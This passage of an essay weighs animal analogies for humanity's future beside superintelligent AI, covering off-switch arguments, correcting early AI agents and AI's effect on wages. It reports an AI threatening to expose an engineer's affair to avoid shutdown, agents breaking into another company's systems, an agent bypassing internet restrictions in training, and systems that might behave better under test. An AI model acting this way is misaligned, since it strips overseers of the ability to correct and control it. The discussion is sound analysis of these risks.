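The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope rejects the inference. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he points out that selection shapes genes, genes build a brain, and the brain then learns throughout a lifetime. A person raised in a city today has a brain that learned there from the beginning, not one that learned on the savannah and then moved. Pope therefore thinks the invention of contraception is a poor example of a trained system changing its behaviour in a new setting, because it compares two separately trained systems, ancestral humans and modern ones.

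The two kinds of learning also run at very different speeds. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates per second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while selection changes the balance of genes only once. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass knowledge on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only 1/10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't run a billion steps of learning and then throw the results away, so he sees no reason to expect this mechanism to cause a similar jump in AI progress. He does think progress could speed up suddenly in other ways, for instance if AIs took over much of AI research.

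Pope also argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have rewarded them for valuing it. According to a reader's summary of that essay, AI systems can learn from plentiful examples of people following complex goals. This seems to be an advantage, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest.

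Pope thinks evolution can teach AI developers very little. He illustrates this with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company fit landmines in place of hubcaps. He says other carmakers have almost nothing to learn from these explosions.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the exact mechanism rarely carries over. He adds that it would matter if the company with the landmines had also built the world's best cars and come to dominate the market.

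Pope has the stronger argument on speed, because his explanation of the human case depends on facts about genes and death that don't apply to AI. He is less convincing on goals. Natural selection acted on what people did, whatever their motives, and training similarly scores what a system does. Two motives that lead to the same behaviour get the same reward, as with the 1,000 answers. But this argument doesn't depend on evolution, so the comparison illustrates it vividly but adds little evidence.

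The human example is also a partial success for natural selection. Eight billion people now carry copies of human genes. Selection produced a strong and fairly reliable concern for children, though that is different from a concern for genes. Many people badly want children, and some adopt children who carry none of their genes and love them anyway.

### Correcting machines while they are clumsy

Agar accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but he thinks it is reasonable to expect a solution. He compares the problem to improving electric car batteries. In early 2016, one of the best electric cars could travel 435 kilometres on a charge. Nobody knew exactly how to make a battery that would last for 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly where to look and had a record of steady improvement. He contrasts this with fetching a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past. Nobody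 has any idea how to do that, and it would be odd to start building cages for one.

Agar's main reason is that machines will become capable agents gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar calls such systems clumsy agents and expects early autonomous machines to be clumsy too, so people will notice when one behaves badly and can correct it. A cancer-research program that decided to give people cancer, for example, would have to persuade them to smoke and use sunbeds, and someone would become suspicious.

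Agar compares building and training AI to raising a child, an idea he takes from Turing. Parents can't guarantee that a child won't grow up to be a murderer, but they can influence how the child turns out. Programmers should have an easier job than parents, because they can rewrite code that causes problems.

The last claim has not held up well. A system made of billions of trained numbers has no single line of code that makes it lie to the user, so developers usually have to retrain it and hope that the new behaviour holds. But unlike parents, they can copy a system, run the same test on it thousands of times, and go back to an earlier version.

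Pope argues that developers can control a system in this way without understanding how it works inside. Natural selection depends on random mutations and on which carriers reproduce. Training calculates whether to raise or lower each of the system's internal numbers to improve its score. This makes training far more precise than natural selection, but only at raising the score. If the score rewards answers that the raters wrongly believe, training will produce those answers more efficiently too.

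Testing before release can't rule out rare failures. If a company runs 1,000 independent tests without a failure, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If people use the system a million times a day, it could still fail nearly 3,000 times a day. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the system doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

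Events in 2026 give Agar some support. OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). As Agar predicted makers would, OpenAI found a fault while it could still keep the model from the public.

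Other cases went less smoothly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In September, another agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

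In each of these cases OpenAI eventually found the problem and could still act on it, whereas gorillas have no such control over logging companies. But Agar expected progress in AI to bring the solution with it, and these systems were among the most advanced in the world. Their makers were better at stopping them than at giving them the right goals. The delay in July is more worrying, because a clumsy agent is easy to correct only if somebody notices what it has done.

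### Why did chimpanzees never switch humanity off?

In 1951, Turing suggested that humans might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought that humans should still feel greatly humbled.

Bostrom went further in a TED talk covered in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, asking, "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity?" They certainly had reasons to, and humans have an off switch of a kind, he said, miming choking. His answer is that people can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

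A simpler answer is that chimpanzees never controlled anything humans needed. If early humans had depended on chimpanzees for all their food, and the chimpanzees had understood what they were feeding, they could have stopped humans by withholding food. AI depends on electricity, chips and buildings that people own and maintain. Bostrom also asked about the Neanderthals, who are a harder case because they could presumably recognise a rival and had the weapons to kill one. But they hadn't made *Homo sapiens* either, and they controlled none of its supplies.

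Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, replies that a superintelligence would already have thought of its off switch and taken steps to protect it. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, even if it has no fear of death. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if somebody turns the robot off. Russell says that, faced with a superintelligence, people could no more "just switch it off" than they could beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

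Lee Sedol lost his match against AlphaGo, but the engineers who ran the program could have shut it down at any time, because AlphaGo could only choose moves on a board. An off switch works only as long as the system can't tamper with the switch, influence the people who guard it, or move to another computer. Russell's argument applies once a system can do at least one of these things, and companies keep connecting their systems to the internet because access makes the systems more useful.

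Hinton told Zhao that a much smarter AI would simply talk whoever was in charge of the switch out of using it, perhaps by explaining that the electricity would fail and people would starve. He also described a test in which an AI learned that an engineer might turn it off. The AI had read emails suggesting that the engineer was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Researchers set up the situation, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it does show that a system can treat the person at the switch as an obstacle.

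The AI's warning about the electricity might also be true. Bostrom also said in his talk that people become dependent on their systems, and he asked where the off switch to the internet is. Suppose that turning off a dangerous AI would prevent $50 billion of damage, and that turning it off costs $1 billion in lost services. Turning it off makes sense if there is more than a 2% chance that it is dangerous. If businesses come to rely on it so heavily that the cost rises to $25 billion, the chance has to be above 50%. The AI could then avoid being turned off just by keeping people's estimate of that chance below 50%.

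Russell's solution is to build a machine that has a reason to let people switch it off. He explains in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that a machine designed to give people what they want, but unsure what that is, would take an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it was probably doing something wrong.

For example, suppose a robot estimates an 80% chance that its plan would bring its owner a benefit worth 10 and a 20% chance that it would do harm worth 20. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected benefit is 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If it leaves the switch alone, and its owner always recognises a bad plan, the expected benefit is 8, because the owner stops the plan only when it is harmful. A robot that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

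If the owner judged plans correctly only 60% of the time, however, leaving the switch alone would bring just 3.2, and the robot would do better to disable it. Russell accepts that people's judgement matters. He rejects a fixed rule that a machine must always let a human switch it off, and gives the example of a self-driving car with a five-year-old inside. But a superintelligence might consider most adults' judgement no better than the five-year-old's. Overriding them would be fine if it had understood correctly what people want, but the switch is there in case it has misunderstood.

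### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton has given up on keeping a superintelligence under control by force. He told Zhao that an AI much smarter than people will be able to take over if it wants to, so people have to make sure that it doesn't want to. He could think of only one example of a much less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother.

The baby succeeds because of what evolution built into the mother. She can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind, and she cares about the child. Hinton wants developers to build something similar into AI, so that it cares more about people than about itself. In this arrangement "we're the babies", and he says the leaders of technology companies won't like it because they imagine themselves as the boss and the AI as a very clever assistant.

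He thinks a superintelligence with this kind of care would choose to keep it, even though it could rewrite its own code. Most mothers wouldn't turn off their maternal instincts if they could, because they know the child would suffer. If one AI turned against people, he expects that only other caring AIs could restrain it. Agar likewise expects a community of AIs to keep its violent members in check.

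Hinton also sees a political advantage. Rival countries won't share ways of making AI smarter, but none of them wants AI to take over. He suggests that research institutes in each country test ways to keep AI from wanting control, and that they share the results without revealing how their best systems work. He doubts that the United States will join while Trump is president.

Hinton's proposal fits the gorilla comparison better than many replies to it, because what happens to gorillas depends heavily on what particular people want. But a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get milk and comfort by crying, but its mother decides where it lives, what it eats and when it sleeps. People in that position would be safe and well looked after, but they would have lost the autonomy that Russell's gorilla problem is about. A baby eventually grows up and makes its own decisions, and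 Hinton doesn't explain when, or whether, people would do the same.

A mother and her baby may not be the only example. Dogs get people to feed and shelter them, although in their case people did the breeding. If dogs count, humans have already been in the mother's position, and some dogs have fared worse than others.

A maternal instinct would also be hard to build into an AI. Evolution produced maternal care over many millions of years because a mother's genes survive through her young. A developer would have to produce it by training, and a system that cared about people might score the same as one that had only learned to sound caring. Human mothers usually love their children, but some neglect or abandon them. Such failures might be tolerable when spread across millions of families, but could be disastrous if one superintelligence were looking after everybody.

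A mother also puts her own child ahead of other people's. An AI that felt this way about its users might protect them at a stranger's expense, and one that cared for everyone would have to settle conflicts between people. Hinton raises a version of this problem when he says that people disagree so deeply that aligning AI with human values is like trying to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other.

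### The choice not to build it

The most reliable way for people to control a dangerous machine is not to build it. Russell says in his talk that nothing will really get rid of the queasy feeling about making something smarter than ourselves "except stop doing AI". He immediately rules this out because the benefits are so large and because he is an AI researcher.

Agar also thinks the benefits justify some risk. He expects AI to find patterns in cancer data that are too complex for people, and to help with poverty and climate change. Going for a jog slightly raises your chance of dying of a heart attack that morning, but it is still sensible for most healthy people. Unlike a jogger, however, a company that builds a superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who never agreed to it.

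Agar's argument also depends on the chance of disaster being low, which he bases on his claim that makers will correct their machines along the way. If that claim is too optimistic, his case for carrying on is too optimistic as well.

A company can still run a model it has decided not to release, and thieves can still steal it. OpenAI, for example, had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided against releasing it. Deciding not to train a system is harder, because that decision comes before anyone has test results to support it.

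No single company decides whether a dangerous AI system gets built. Suppose ten companies could each build one, and each had an independent 90% chance of deciding not to. The chance that all ten would hold back is only about 35%. To raise that chance much, governments would have to bind the companies to enforceable agreements.

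## What do comparisons with ants, horses and dogs suggest instead?

Gorillas are only one example of how a much more intelligent species can treat another. Humans are also much more intelligent than ants, horses, dogs and chickens, and treat them very differently. Writers on AI have used all four as models of humanity's future.

### Ants in the way of a dam

In October 2015, when Stephen Hawking was answering questions from the public on Reddit (UPI, 2015), a teacher asked him what she should teach her students about AI. He replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" (Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). Somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he said, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, the ants will drown. In the same session he suggested that machines might one day exceed human intelligence by more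 than humans exceed snails (Quartz's *Stephen Hawking*). He used the anthill example again in his last book, published in 2018.

Hawking's comparison with ants illustrates indifference. The engineer gets nothing from the ants and has nothing against them, but they die because they live in an area that will be flooded. Hawking applied the comparison only to an AI whose goals aren't aligned with people's.

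The ants' fate also depends on how much it would cost to spare them. Suppose the dam costs $100 million and moving every anthill would add $50,000, or 0.05%. An engineer who cared even slightly about ants might pay that. The ants drown only if the engineer cares almost nothing about them or if saving them is expensive. Sparing eight billion people, with their farms and cities, could require a large sacrifice from an AI that wanted most of the planet's land and energy, but perhaps only a small one if the AI's projects were smaller or in space.

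Real dam builders are not always indifferent to what lives in the valley. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act the next year, and the valley was flooded. People's concern for the fish didn't save its habitat, but the species survived because biologists had moved some of the fish to another river.

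Dams have also done little harm to ants as a whole, because ants live almost everywhere. The anthill is therefore a better analogy for people losing a particular place than for human extinction, unless the AI's project covers the whole Earth. The example also leaves out bargaining. Grace argued that ants could do useful work for people if people could talk to them.

### Horses and the tractor

Unlike ants, horses did work that people badly needed. In 1910 American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules, and draft animals provided most of the power on every type of farm, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The number of horses and mules fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958 (Csorba, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, 1959), while the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast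 AgNet, 2026).

The decline got faster as tractors improved. Csorba's figures imply that the number of horses and mules fell by about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940, 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year after that. Farmers didn't dislike their horses, and many kept old ones after buying a tractor. In 1940 inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms, so most of the early decline probably came from farmers breeding fewer foals. By 1956 the share had risen to 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

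In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief wrote that people would become less important in production, just as horses had on farms until tractors replaced them all. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he said that earlier machines had replaced human muscle, but computers were taking over the work of the nervous system.

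So far he has been wrong about people. US unemployment was above 10% in 1982 and has generally been far lower since. But *Learning more from horse employment history* points out that similar predictions about horses were also wrong for a long time. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, and some observers expected canals to put horses out of work. Cheaper transport led people to send more goods, and horses stayed in demand. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

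Tractors replaced horses for good only once they could do nearly all of the horses' jobs, which took decades. Early tractors were huge and couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. A model that could do this appeared in 1924, and rubber tyres later made tractors useful for hauling too. A farmer who said in 1915 that there would always be light jobs for horses was right about the tractors of the time but didn't foresee these improvements.

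People who cite the history of automation to reassure workers are in effect comparing AI to the railway, which did some jobs and created others. Leontief compared it to the tractor, which replaced horses on farms. We can't tell from the record of human employment which comparison is right, because no machine until now has been able to do most of what people do. In the same way, the wide use of horses in 1900 was no evidence that tractors wouldn't replace them.

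### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer Leontief with the principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in the work for which it gives up least.

Suppose that in an hour, an AI can produce 100 meals or 1,000 reports, and a human can produce two meals or one report. Cooking a meal takes the AI as long as writing ten reports, but takes the human only as long as writing half a report. If the human cooks two meals and trades them to the AI's owner for five reports each, he gets ten reports for an hour's work instead of one. The owner gives up ten reports but saves enough AI time to produce 20. Both gain, even though the AI is 50 times faster at cooking.

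This works because AI-hours are scarce, so an hour spent on cooking means fewer reports. Suppose instead that anybody can buy as many AI-hours as they want for $1 each. A meal then costs one cent, and nobody will pay the human more than that, so he earns two cents an hour. His comparative advantage is still in cooking, since writing reports would pay him only a tenth of a cent an hour, but it does him very little good.

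Two cents an hour would be enough to live on if a meal cost one cent, but that price covers only the cooking. If the ingredients for one dinner cost $1, he would have to work 50 hours to buy them. Cheaper hay didn't save the horses for the same reason. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but a horse still needed a stable, a vet and the farmer's time, and eventually it cost more to keep than its work was worth.

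In this example the human's wage is always 2% of the price of an AI-hour. For him to earn $20 an hour, an AI-hour would have to sell for $1,000. Much of the argument about wages therefore depends on whether AI will stay scarce enough to sell at that price.

### Will AI stay scarce?

Noah Smith, who compared life alongside AI to sleeping next to a tiger, is more hopeful about people's jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), he argues that well-paid work could survive even if AI became better than people at everything, because AI needs computing power, which will always be limited, and human brains don't. He rejects the reply that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. As AI gets more abundant, he argues, society gets richer and demands more of it, so there will always be something better for an AI to do than the jobs left to people.

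Smith is right that abundance can't abolish comparative advantage, but that doesn't determine human wages. If AI-hours sell for $1,000 and cost $1 to produce, companies have a strong incentive to produce more, and the price will fall towards $1 unless something stops them. Smith suggests that the rising cost of each new generation of chip factories might do so. But newer factories have also made computing far cheaper per calculation, which weakens his evidence. A commenter on *What about the horses* adds that a new human worker takes about 20 years and a few hundred thousand dollars to produce, while a new AI worker might take 20 minutes.

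Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance that human wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three by 2045, and two in three by 2125. He starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is *aAL*^(*a*−1)*K*^*b*. If an AI can do any job a person can, running more AIs is like adding workers.

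With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the wage falls by about 84% if AI multiplies the amount of labour by 100 and nothing else changes. If factories and roads also multiply by 100, the wage returns to its original level. But production also needs land, and nobody can make much more of it. If land's exponent is 0.1 and capital's is 0.3, the wage still falls by about 37%.

Better technology could make up for this. In the last case, a rise of about 58% in *A* would restore the wage, which seems modest for an economy with 100 times as many workers, many of them inventing things. Barnett accepts that this might keep wages steady or raise them for many years, but he is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress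 slows, the fixed supply of land and energy should push wages down.

In the past, starvation set a lower limit on wages. When wages fell below what people needed to live, the population shrank and labour became scarce again. With AI workers, the limit would be the cost of running an AI, which could be much lower. Commenters on *What about the horses* imagine a person whose brain and body need 100 watts competing with an AI that needs ten. A person can't live for long on a wage that buys less than 100 watts, so employers would choose the cheaper AI.

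Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith says that horses lost out because they competed with other uses for city land and human time, and that competition for energy could do the same to people. When he reposted the essay on his blog Noahpinion in 2026, he said that his optimism had always been conditional, and that the real economic danger was AI taking too much land and energy. He wants laws to limit how much of both data centres can use. Barnett also thinks regulation could protect wages. If the law kept AI-hours scarce, Smith's condition would hold, but people would have chosen that scarcity, and comparative advantage alone would not have protected them.

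The other economic reply is that people and AI are not close enough substitutes. *What about the horses* argues that engines were better than horses by roughly the same factor at every task, whereas AI might be worth 1,000 people at programming but only two at economics, which leaves people something to specialise in. It adds that people can use new technology, but a horse can't drive a tractor. *You are not a horse* similarly objects that the pessimists' case depends entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution.

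The point about using technology is sound, and it explains much of the rise in human wages since the Industrial Revolution. The point about substitutes is weaker, because farmers replaced horses with tractors even though horses could feed themselves on grass, reproduce and find their own way along a road, which no tractor could do. A machine can replace a worker without matching all of the worker's abilities if it does the job that somebody is paying for and costs less.

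Some jobs will presumably remain because customers want a human to do them. Horses still race and give rides, and their numbers have slowly recovered since a low point in the 1970s, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. People may keep paying to watch human athletes or talk to a human therapist. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that far fewer horses work in entertainment than once worked on farms, and no economic law guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one.

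### Horses had no property and no vote

Losing their jobs was a disaster for horses because they had no other way to get food. The horse belonged to the farmer who bought the tractor, and the farmer kept the savings. People, however, own houses, land and shares in companies, including the companies that build AI. A person with enough shares could live very well in an economy where human work was worth two cents an hour. This is why Barnett is optimistic about human welfare overall, as he expects that people could live on investments, welfare payments and charity.

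People can also vote to tax AI companies and share the money. This is probably the most important difference between workers and horses, because human labour could then become worthless without people becoming poor.

But property and votes protect people unevenly. Many people own almost nothing except their ability to work. A garment worker in Bangladesh can't vote on how the United States taxes its AI companies, even if their products put her out of work. Governments have also had practical reasons to listen to their citizens, who pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. A government that got its revenue from data centres and its security from machines would need its citizens' cooperation much less. Barnett himself says that people could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and by then they might be unable to earn a living.

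These protections also assume that people still control the AI. Property is worth something to its owner only if somebody enforces the law, as the Lakota found with the Black Hills. The horse comparison works best for the period when AI does most of the work and humans still make the laws. We can learn little from it about a superintelligence that no longer obeys those laws.

### Dogs, and what people did to wolves

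In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the Christchurch newspaper The Press on 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler imagines machines evolving until they rule the Earth. People will then be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off tame than they are now. He reasons that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep very kindly on the whole, and that machines will have reason to treat people kindly because they will need people to maintain them.

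The letter is partly a joke, and Butler doesn't recommend this comfortable future. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* recounts that he ends the letter by demanding that people destroy every machine. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler returns to the horse and the dog and calls such a future dishonourable, but he remarks that many people seem inclined to accept it.

In 1863 it was reasonable to group horses and dogs together as animals that people looked after because they were useful. A century later their situations looked very different, because people had mostly wanted horses for work that tractors could now do, while they increasingly wanted dogs for company. If people's safety depends on their being useful to machines, as Butler supposed, they could lose it once machines can maintain themselves.

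Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made the comparison with dogs in a 1987 interview with Anthony Liversidge. Liversidge asked whether robots could be friends with people. Shannon said yes, then said he could imagine a time "when we will be to robots as dogs are to humans", according to the text in *Claude Elwood Shannon*. He also doubted that machines "would take over", according to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* nevertheless presents the dog remark as a warning about superintelligence, and the popular version adds that he was rooting for the machines.

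As with Hinton's mother and baby, though, only one side would make the important decisions, including whether the dog has puppies. Many pets live comfortably this way, but most of the world's dogs are probably strays or village dogs that get little care.

Domestication also changed the animals themselves. Dogs descend from wolves that began living near people at least 15,000 years ago. By most estimates, their brains are now considerably smaller than those of wolves of the same size. When a dog can't get food out of a container, it tends to look at a nearby person, while a wolf raised by people is more likely to keep trying. Breeders have given bulldogs such large heads that most litters are born by caesarean section. Dogs now far outnumber wolves, by several hundred million to a few hundred thousand, but the wolves that first scavenged near human camps could not have foreseen how their descendants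 would change.

This kind of change can happen quickly. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in 1959, and by the tenth generation almost a fifth of the pups were eager for human company. Ten human generations would take about 250 years, so an AI is unlikely to tame people soon by breeding them. People could become more dependent much faster by leaving decisions to AI and losing the habit of making them, as a driver who always follows directions may never learn the roads.

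Hinton's hope that AI will care for people as a mother cares for her baby is kinder than Shannon's comparison with dogs, because mothers usually want their children to grow up, while many owners like their dogs to stay as they are. An AI that loved people the way owners love dogs might keep them safe but discourage whatever made them harder to look after.

### Chickens

Hinton has also said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you aren't the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, roughly three for each person and far more than any other bird. They are also much more numerous than their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, has ever been, because people want to eat them.

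Farms usually slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks old. Breeders have made the birds grow so fast that many have trouble walking. At eight weeks, a breed from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as one from 1957. Billions of birds live short and often miserable lives because they are useful to a more intelligent species.

The treatment of chickens counts against the idea that people would be safe as long as they had something an AI wanted. Horses suffered when people stopped needing them, but chickens are useful to people and suffer because of it. Being useful protects those who can refuse to cooperate or leave, and chickens can do neither. It is hard to say what an AI would want from human bodies. An AI that had learned to seek human approval might keep large numbers of people in whatever condition made them approve most reliably. That is much more speculative than the loss of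 jobs, since companies already have an obvious motive to replace workers.

### How the choice of animal decides the outcome

| Animal | What the stronger party wants | What the weaker party still offers | Likely outcome | Main disanalogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Their land and its resources | Income from tourists, scientific interest | Decline, except where people protect them | People are building the AI |
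| Ants | Something else entirely | Nothing it knows how to use | Harm wherever they are in the way | People can object to the dam |
| Horses | Cheap work | Work, until a machine costs less than their keep | Numbers collapse | People own property and vote |
| Dogs | Company | Affection | Comfort for some, control for none | Nobody has bred people to please an AI |
| Chickens | Meat and eggs | Their bodies | Huge numbers, poor lives | AI has no obvious use for human bodies |

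The likely outcome in each row follows mostly from the two columns before it. Someone who compares people to ants has already assumed that an AI wouldn't care about people and couldn't use them, or, if they choose dogs, that it would enjoy having people around. As Barnett argued about Cotra's baby chimpanzee, the comparison makes the assumption vivid but isn't evidence for it.

The difference in intelligence explains very little of the variation between the rows. Pigs are probably about as clever as dogs, but in much of the world people eat pigs and keep dogs as pets. The fortunes of American horses changed between 1920 and 1958 because tractors improved, not because horses became less intelligent or farmers more so.

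Several of the comparisons could also be true at once, so choosing just one would not help much. A company's AI might take over an accountant's job, as tractors took over the work of horses. The same AI might buy the farmland outside her town for a data centre without considering her, as people build over ants' nests. The AI on her phone might meanwhile be devoted to her, as many owners are to their dogs.

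Each comparison is more useful when people can check its assumption. Those who compare humans to horses can track whether the price of AI-hours keeps falling and what happens to wages in the jobs AI does best. Those who compare humans to ants need evidence that AI systems will continue a task they know will hurt somebody, which researchers can test on today's systems. Those who hope AI will look after humans as humans look after dogs or babies need to show that developers can train an AI to care about people.
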